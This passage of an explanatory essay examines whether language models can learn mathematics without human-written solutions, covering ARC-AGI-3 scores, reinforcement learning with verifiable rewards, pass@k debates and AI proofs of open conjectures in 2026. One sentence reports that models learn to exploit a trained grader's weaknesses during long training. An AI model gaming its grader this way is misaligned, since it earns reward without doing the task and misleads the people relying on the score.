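Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*). In September, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes observations and actions between the game and the model. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context.

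This is strong evidence against the simple form of the prediction, that systems built on language models must fail at such games for lack of worked examples. The games come without instructions, and the organisers don't publish solutions. Anyone who predicted this failure in March was wrong within six months. The result doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where a solver usually knows the rules and has to find an argument. It is also weak evidence about next-token prediction alone, because these systems have had a great deal of other training.

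The source of the gain is less clear. The harness explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but not the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Better handling of images may have contributed. *DiG-bench* (2026) reproduced the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible in short strings of text, and on these versions people no longer had the efficiency advantage they have on the originals. This suggests that part of the early failure came from trouble seeing the grid rather than trouble discovering rules.

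Practice is another possible explanation. A developer can build many more games in the style of the 25 public ones, let a model play them all, and reward it for completing levels in few actions. The organisers' other games would still be new to the model, but it would have practised the same kind of task. The scores alone don't show whether any developer did this. If one did, the model would have learned from its own attempts at similar games, without anyone writing down how to play them.

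## Can a model learn mathematics without human solutions?

A model can learn to solve problems from its own attempts if something can check them. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model this way. Its accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody showed it a worked solution during that training. But the base model had already trained on a lot of human mathematics, so it is unclear whether it learned new methods or only learned to use the ones it had.

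### Attempts, checks and rewards

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a verifier checks each one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make accepted attempts more likely and rejected ones less likely. The process repeats with the adjusted model.

Training on the problem about Weng in this way requires only the question and the answer, $10. One attempt might start with her pay per minute, while another might multiply $12 by 5/6 of an hour. Both earn the full reward. Next-token prediction on a worked solution would instead favour the route its author took.

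The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a correct final answer earned a reward of 1. The program then compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9. Training pushes the model more strongly towards attempts with larger advantages, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. Every step in an attempt shares the same score, so a mistaken step also becomes more likely if the attempt ends in the right answer.

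If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The loop removes the need for worked solutions, but it still needs problems, a verifier and some success at the start. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is roughly k times p when success is rare. With a success rate of 1%, a batch of 64 attempts produces at least one reward 47% of the time. With a success rate of one in a million, only about one batch in 16,000 does.

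Researchers have several ways to get the first successes. Ran-Milo and colleagues used easier problems. Aichberger and colleagues started from a failed attempt, picked a step where the model had been uncertain, asked it for a different step and let it continue from there. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 224 at its first attempt, and this branching method recovered another 170. Simply sampling new steps at the same places recovered 148. The branching prompt included the correct answer as a guide, but the method still recovered 155 to 158 problems without that answer. Branching recovered some problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 separate attempts from scratch.

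### Starting from a few worked examples

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) still used about ten worked examples in *STaR*, an early version of the loop. They put the examples in the prompt, had GPT-J attempt a large set of problems, and kept the solutions that ended in the right answer. They then finetuned the original model on those solutions and repeated the process with the improved model. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 3.1% with the prompt alone, 5.8% after finetuning on answers without solutions, and 10.1% after 36 rounds of the loop, although the loop trained on only a quarter of the problems because the model didn't solve the rest.

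For problems the model had failed to solve, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the right answer and asked it to write steps leading there. They then removed the hint and trained the model on those steps as if it had found them unaided. This raised GSM8K accuracy only to 10.7%, but it helped much more with addition. GPT-J started below 1% on two-digit sums, even with worked examples in the prompt, and reached 32% after one round with hints. Without hints, it made little progress on longer sums until it could do slightly shorter ones.

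Training a model on its own correct solutions works only if the model is already somewhat capable. GPT-2 failed to improve this way, even on addition. Sampling at a higher temperature to collect more correct answers also made the model worse, because it added training examples that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The same problem arises whenever answers are easy to guess. On a question with five options, a fifth of random guesses are correct and therefore enter the training data.

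The model's solutions often resembled human ones. On the GSM8K training problems it solved, it used the same number of calculations as the human solution 53% to 57% of the time. Sometimes it used a different method, and in one case it ignored redundant information and solved a seven-step problem in a single step.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, without giving it worked examples. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before the answer but didn't show it how. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. It learned from about 5.3 million attempts, over 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each.

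The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% was on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem. A majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% for a single attempt, probably from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper. The solutions grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. It also mixed English and Chinese within one solution, because the reward did not penalize this.

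To make a model whose solutions were easier to read, DeepSeek collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another language model rewrote in a more conversational style. DeepSeek then finetuned the base model on the rewritten solutions, and it scored 59.0% on the same competition before any further reinforcement learning. Imitating a few thousand solutions therefore produced about 70% of R1-Zero's gain, which suggests that the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge. Although people had helped edit these solutions, R1-Zero had originally found them through trial and error.

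R1-Zero still depended on people for its problems and, to a greater extent, for its base model's training text. Its mathematical training used about 26,000 exam and competition problems with known answers. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also avoided trained grader models because it had found that models learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses in long training runs. The base model's training text contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that this text enabled the base model to write plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Some web pages in the training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

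### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, which solves the problem of checking proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combined a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning and used Lean as the verifier. It trained on a large collection of human-written problems that another model had translated into Lean. It could also use Lean's library of human-written definitions, theorems and proofs.

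At the International Mathematical Olympiad that year, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. People had translated the problems into Lean for it. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problems and trained on them, which is another way to get early successes on a problem that is too hard at first.

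AlphaProof is unlikely to have copied its solutions. National coaches help choose the Olympiad problems, and they reject proposals that resemble a problem from an earlier competition, however obscure. Critics replied that new problems can still be solved with familiar methods, and that some kinds of algebra suit a program that can try a huge number of steps. The coaches' screening doesn't rule this out, because they compare the problems and not the methods that solve them.

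AlphaGeometry, another Google DeepMind system, learned from theorems and proofs that a program had generated. The program drew random figures, applied rules of deduction to find facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points and lines it depended on. Some proofs needed a point that the theorem didn't mention. For example, marking the midpoint of the base helps prove that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. A language model trained on these proofs learned to suggest such points, and the deduction program derived the remaining steps. A later version solved the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad.

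AlphaGeometry's language model learned by next-token prediction, the training that the sceptical argument associates with human solutions, but no person had written the text it imitated. People did supply the language for describing figures and the rules of deduction. The system's success is also hard to extend to other subjects, since few have a compact set of rules that can generate so many useful theorems.

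### A model that sets its own problems

People still supplied the problems for AlphaProof and R1-Zero. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model invents its own problems and solves them, and a Python program checks the results.

Each task involves a short program, an input and the output it produces. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds the results, so that 1, 2 and 3 give 12. The model may have to predict the 12, find an input that gives 12, or write a program that matches examples of inputs and outputs. Because Python can run the program, nobody has to provide an answer key.

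The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the task, and otherwise it is 1 minus the model's success rate. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in four of eight earns 0.5. The formula therefore gives the most to tasks the model can barely solve, although the researchers describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

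The models practiced only on programs, but they also improved at mathematics. Average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 percentage points for one model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version that had trained more on code. Models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

The "zero" in the title applies only to this last stage of training. The models had already trained on large amounts of human text. Predicting what a program does can't teach a model facts about triangles, but it may teach the model to follow a long calculation carefully and to try another method when one fails, skills that also help in mathematics.

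| System | What people supplied | What the system or a program produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STaR | Text for the base model, about ten worked examples, problems with answers | Solutions |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Text for the base model, problems with answers | Solutions |
| AlphaProof | Text for the base model, problems, Lean and its library | Lean versions of the problems, variations on them, proofs |
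| AlphaGeometry | A language for figures, rules of deduction | Theorems and proofs |
| Absolute Zero | Text for the base model, three types of task, Python | Tasks and solutions |

None of these systems started from nothing. A much stricter test would give a system only the axioms of set theory, with no human text, library or practice problems, and ask it to solve Olympiad problems. Success would show that a machine could rebuild the necessary concepts by itself. The systems in the table show only that a model can become much better at mathematics without anyone writing out solutions to the problems it practises on, but this is still important to the sceptical argument.

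### New methods or better use of old ones?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without enabling it to solve anything new. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of its attempts and never solve the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem would rise from 16% to 45%.

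The measure pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a different picture when k is large:

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

With seven or more attempts, the base model is ahead. Training made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve, but it can no longer solve the other one.

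*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The paper compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on every mathematical benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

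In a separate experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
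| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The decline in pass@256 on Omni-MATH is about 43 problems. On MATH-500, the differences are four or five problems, and the first 150 steps slightly improved the result. So the evidence that the model stopped solving some problems is fairly good on the harder set and weak on the easier one.

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't, but failed on four that the base model solved.

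Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model produce solutions it could already find more often, but does not give it new ones. They attribute this to the number of possible texts. A program learning Go can start with random moves and still win some games, but random text almost never solves a mathematical problem, so the base model has to guide the search. An attempt far from what the model would normally write is usually nonsense, so it gets no reward and becomes even less likely.

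A base model finetuned on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, imitating a stronger solver extended the range of problems a model could solve, while learning from its own attempts did not.

### Lucky answers among a thousand attempts

A high pass@k can come from guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME, it would get at least one correct answer on 64% of the problems.

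To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions that led to right answers on the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The researchers also removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without writing any steps, and the curves still crossed. Results were similar on coding problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a series of tests.

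Judging a solution as sound isn't always easy, however. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct concerns a town of 900 people, who own 195 diamond rings, 367 sets of golf clubs, 562 garden spades and 900 bags of candy hearts. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and 234 own three. The task is to find how many own all four. If that number is x, we can count the owners of each thing and subtract the repeats:

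900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x

The total in brackets is 2,024, and the next two terms together subtract 905. That leaves 1,119 − 3x, so x is 73. The base model set up this equation correctly, but it wrote 1,924 for the total and 805 for the amount to subtract. Both numbers are too small by 100, so the errors happened to cancel and it also got 73. Examples like this don't overturn the general finding, but they suggest that pass@k at a thousand attempts somewhat overstates what a base model can do.

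### Why other studies disagree

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reports gains beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports such gains, for training in which the problems follow a planned order. These claims can be compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, because the outcome depends on how long the training lasts and which problems it includes.

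In the Omni-MATH experiment, Yue and colleagues trained for at most 450 steps with 128 problems per step, so the model would have gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps but went through its data only 1.6 times. Repeating a small set may encourage a model to settle on a few solutions that work, while a longer run on varied problems gives it more chances to build on what it has learned. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher. They leave open whether much more training would reverse the result.

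The choice of problems matters at least as much. Suppose we add a third problem to the imaginary test that the base model solves once in a billion attempts and the trained model solves in 40% of attempts. At 256 attempts, the trained model now scores 66.7% and the base model 66.5%, so adding this one problem cancels the base model's advantage. Benchmarks such as MATH-500, on which the base model already solves nearly everything at 256 attempts, cannot show gains of this kind.

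A model can learn to solve problems that were beyond it by starting with easier ones. Before Zelikman and colleagues trained it, GPT-J got almost no sums of three or more digits right. After 16 rounds of training, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right. The original model could not have matched that in any practical number of attempts. But the examples in the prompt showed how to add column by column and carry, so the model had learned to use a known method reliably. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit with OMEGA, where reinforcement learning often helped on harder problems of a familiar type but rarely on those that needed a new method.

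Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that models finetuned on written solutions lose the ability to solve some problems they could solve before, as models trained with reinforcement learning do. They traced this loss to "forks in the road", points at which several continuations look equally good and the solution doesn't explain why its author chose one.

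One test of this used a path-finding task based on the one by Bachmann and Nagarajan. When the solutions ran forwards from the start, so that the first step was a choice between branches, pass@1 improved steadily, but pass@k for large k first rose and then fell. The model became very confident in its choice of branch, whether or not the choice was right. When the solutions ran backwards from the end, there was no choice to make, and the model soon solved nearly everything at every k. Another experiment, using reinforcement learning, showed the same contrast.

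The arrangement of the training data also affected results on GSM8K. In one version, half the problems had a solution in ordinary language and the other half had one in code. In another, every problem had both. The overall mixture was the same, but pass@k for large k dropped sharply with the first version and only a little with the second. With only one kind of solution per problem, the model learned to commit to one approach even without a good reason to.

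Nguyen and colleagues made the model begin its attempts in different ways, which recovered part of the lost coverage without further training. At least some of the missing solutions were therefore still available. Pass@256 can't easily distinguish a method a model has lost from one it rarely uses. If the trained model in the imaginary test solved the second problem once in 10,000 attempts instead of never, its pass@256 on that problem would be only 2.5%.

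These results make the strongest version of either claim hard to defend. Reinforcement learning can train a model to solve problems that its base model would practically never solve, so it does more than select among solutions the base model readily produces. But in the open experiments on mathematics, it mostly combines and strengthens steps that the base model could already produce. This can be enough to solve very difficult problems, as AlphaProof did with the hardest problem of an Olympiad.

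### Answers in a different place

Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from the way programs mark the answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a science question about a girl's average speed. The base model ended with the sentence "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model gave the same answer but put the B in a box, a piece of mathematical formatting. A marking program that checked only boxed answers counted the trained model as right and the base model as wrong.

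Lyu regraded the same outputs with a program that found answers in either place. On 500 questions from one science test, the apparent gain shrank from 30.6 percentage points to 9.8. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of it came from a change in format. When language models read the responses instead, that share was 77%.

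This weakens the claim that training on mathematics improves a model's general reasoning, at least for these models of about 7 billion parameters. Lyu found almost no such effect in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. Lyu also chose the marking programs and prompts, so the percentages don't apply directly to developers' published scores.

The effect was close to zero on GSM8K and MATH-500, because the base models already put nearly all their answers to those problems in boxes. Format can still matter in mathematics with other prompts. Lyu cites an experiment in which rewarding a model only for writing a box produced about half the gain on MATH-500 that rewarding correct answers did. Yue and colleagues likewise gave their base models no examples, and report that the models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Some of the jump from 34.5% to 74.4% on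 MATH-500 in their first 150 training steps may therefore have come from learning to finish with a readable answer. That would also help explain why the base model did so well when it had 256 attempts at each problem.

### What outsiders know about the models of 2026

The best public descriptions of this training cover open models. Their developers usually finetune a base model on long worked solutions, many of them written by other models, and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek did the same for the version of R1 that it recommended to users, and added further rounds of both. R1-Zero is more useful as an experiment because it skips the finetuning on worked solutions.

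DeepSeek published the number of problems, the rules for rewards and the length of training, but comparable figures for the leading closed models of 2026 don't seem to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many solutions the companies commissioned from experts, how many problems the models practised on, or how much of that practice used Lean or another proof checker. They also can't run the comparison that Yue and colleagues made, because it requires access to the base model. If a closed model solves a problem that no open base model can, it may have learned the necessary step from a solution in its training data, from millions of its own attempts, or from both.

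## What do machine proofs of open problems show about imitation?

If nobody has solved a problem, a model's training data cannot contain a worked solution to it. A correct proof of an open problem therefore refutes the simplest sceptical claim, that language models can only reproduce solutions people have already written. AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026, including one in November that settled the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

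We can learn much less from these proofs about what a model could do in a field where people have written nothing. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years and on the other well-known problems for decades, producing partial results, related theorems and approaches that nearly worked. A model can learn every tool it needs from that literature and still have to find a combination that nobody has tried. How strongly such a proof counts against imitation depends on what it adds to those tools.

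### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

In the spring of 2025, language models failed at nearly every olympiad problem that asked for a full proof. By July, some had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes AI at the end of that year as better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt still judged the models capable of solving problems about as hard as contest problems.

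The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes an early claim by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt. He said GPT-5 had solved an open problem with techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual methods. A model that only matched the problem to similar ones should have tried the usual methods. But this was one mathematician's account, and peer review was still pending.

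Litt's estimate was out of date by May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Nine points in a 3-by-3 grid with spacing 1, for example, have 12 such pairs. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946 and conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number grows faster than n by a factor of a fixed power of n. According to Alberto, it did this during OpenAI's usual evaluations, and mathematicians who examined the result praised it highly. One saw it as a sign that AI can have original and ingenious ideas.

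On 10 July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. According to this 50-year-old conjecture, any network in which every link lies on some loop has a collection of loops that together cover each link exactly twice. The model took one hour, although the user had told it to work for at least eight hours before giving up.

Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted that the company's model Fable had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes this map. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches a small region around each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture said that whenever this determinant is a constant other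 than zero, another polynomial map undoes the first. A counterexample has to send two different points to the same place, so people can check one by direct calculation, even if it was hard to find.

So the model may simply have tried a huge number of maps until one worked. Alberto reports that Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, studied Fable's counterexample in detail and thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found it. Alberto also says that Fable worked alone. If Tao and Alberto are both right, the model must have had some way to narrow the search, though it could have learned this from earlier attempts on the conjecture.

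### Fluids and a flood of manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can break down. Its agents had solved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force.

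Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the following day, says that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean. It reports that a few hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. Their work followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. When two groups get so far at almost the same time, the existing literature has probably made the problem solvable. The groups had also been in contact, so they may not have worked entirely independently. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution.

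In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results among them. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so neither figure is a count of confirmed solutions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function:

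ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

The sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and a standard technique extends the function to other complex numbers. The extended function is zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that these other zeros all lie on the vertical line where the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If one had real part 0.6, the number of primes up to x could differ from its expected value by roughly x^0.6. If they all have real part 1/2, it differs by little more than x^0.5. For x = 10²⁰, the error would be about a trillion in the first case and about ten billion in the second.

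In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved the best result on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude drew on decades of their work to raise this to at least 67.2%. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. One person posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians studied the result and put it in context. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result a major advance on the distribution of primes, but said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

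On 20 November, Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. In passages quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but only expects to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis with more time. The generalised version here covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in equally spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

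Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks of the Lean files, which he completed the next day. He compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran every file through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, and rechecked everything the theorems depend on with a second, independently written kernel. None of the checks found an error.

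That same day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several proof checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid argument. Their certificate covers only the original hypothesis, while Rubinstein's checks cover all five theorems in the Lean files, including the generalised version. Reports that mention only the original hypothesis are therefore probably based on the certificate.

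A checker confirms that an argument proves the statement in a file, but not that the statement correctly expresses the open problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib and found that they matched. The proof could be wrong only if separately written kernels all shared a bug or Mathlib's own statement was wrong. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, which makes a shared bug unlikely.

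Claude seems to have had no finished human proof to copy. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages and shown it to colleagues months earlier. But thezvi describes it as a distinct approach and says that, by Masullo's own account, it is far from ready and has many problems.

### What the proof borrows and what it adds

Alpöge's proof is the best-documented case for telling known techniques from new ones. According to his note, it derives from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials play a role like that of whole numbers.

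Stepanov's method limits the number of points on a curve without finding them. It constructs a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but has a repeated zero at each of the points. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. So if there are N points and the polynomial has an m-fold zero at each:

N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

For example, if the degree is 600 and each zero is 20-fold, there can be at most 30 points. The method works well if the multiplicity m can be made large without raising the degree too much.

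Derivatives show whether a zero is repeated. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, so its derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, which is the main obstacle to using Stepanov's method on the original Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetrical function, into another. Alpöge says each lift plays the role of one repetition. He credits Claude with the surprising suggestion to use about √X lifts when the argument concerns primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

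Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech news report, summarises Rubinstein's explanation of why such a construction helps. The proof builds objects that are divisible many times over, which conflicts with a limit on their size. The same conflict arises on a small scale with ordinary numbers. A positive whole number that is divisible by 3 ten times is at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so a whole number that is divisible by 3 ten times but is below 50,000 must be zero.

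*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* maps out how the rest of the argument works. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) identifies one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate puts a ceiling on certain sums over primes:

sum at x ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

Here ε is a small positive number, and the ceiling holds for every x in certain windows from Y to Y^(3/2), which occur for arbitrarily large Y. With ε = 0.001, the ceiling is x^0.509. A zero with real part 0.6 would cause swings of about x^0.6, which would exceed it. The first of the easier steps makes this precise and rules out any zero to the right of the line. The other uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs any zero off the line with one on the opposite side, so ruling out zeros to the right also rules them out to the left.

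The estimate relies on theta lifts, Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, and bounds of a kind that comes from Iwasawa theory. People had developed all of these tools before Claude used them, and the Lean code builds on the definitions and theorems in Mathlib. The new part appears to be how the proof combines them, especially its use of a very long chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros.

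This description depends heavily on Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. According to the Hindustan Times, he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

Besides posing the problem, he says, he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and found the right situation in which to try them, and Claude then took the work much further than he had. His contribution makes the proof weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can do unaided, although the proof solves a much harder problem. According to thezvi, the timeline in the note begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about a "Stepanov determinant". If so, some of the earlier work behind the proof may also have come from a model.

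Other experts can't yet say with much confidence how original the central estimate is. Root.cz reports two expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that let readers follow the argument step by step in ordinary mathematical language. But AI contributed heavily to both, and no one had yet independently reviewed them in full. Shorter accounts leave gaps at the hardest point. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but does not derive the key arithmetic bound. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

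It should soon be easier to judge whether the proof's central idea is more than a lucky calculation. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof, less than half a percent of the original length. Four days later the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension to another family of zeta functions, though its Lean code assumes three outside results that reviewers still had to check against the published theorems. If many people can adapt the idea this quickly, it is likely to be a method others can learn and reuse.

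### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of their successes can't show how often models fail. After OpenAI published ten results in August, the company's Noam Brown said its model had also tried and failed to solve other major problems. The Riemann hypothesis result is less open to this objection than the earlier ones, because people had named that problem for decades as the one that would show what AI could do, but it is still only one problem.

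Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tested OpenAI's models on a random sample of conjectures instead. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026 and used language models to remove those already settled. From the remaining papers they drew 200 at random, and then one conjecture from each. The models made up to three attempts at each conjecture, with the second and third starting from the notes of the earlier ones.

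| Attempt | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed an answer to 125 of the 200 conjectures, and the median cost of an attempt was under $2 in each round. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each answer, and about 105 (84%) passed. Jenne and colleagues stress that this is not the number of problems solved. No expert checked the answers, and the copy might miss the same errors as the model that wrote them.

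The counterexamples were mostly familiar. The reviewing models rated about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. Some of the conjectures failed for a network of five points joined in a ring, and one failed for a network with a single point. In many such cases, whoever made the conjecture had probably forgotten to exclude a trivial exception. Several answers listed extra conditions that would rule out the counterexample.

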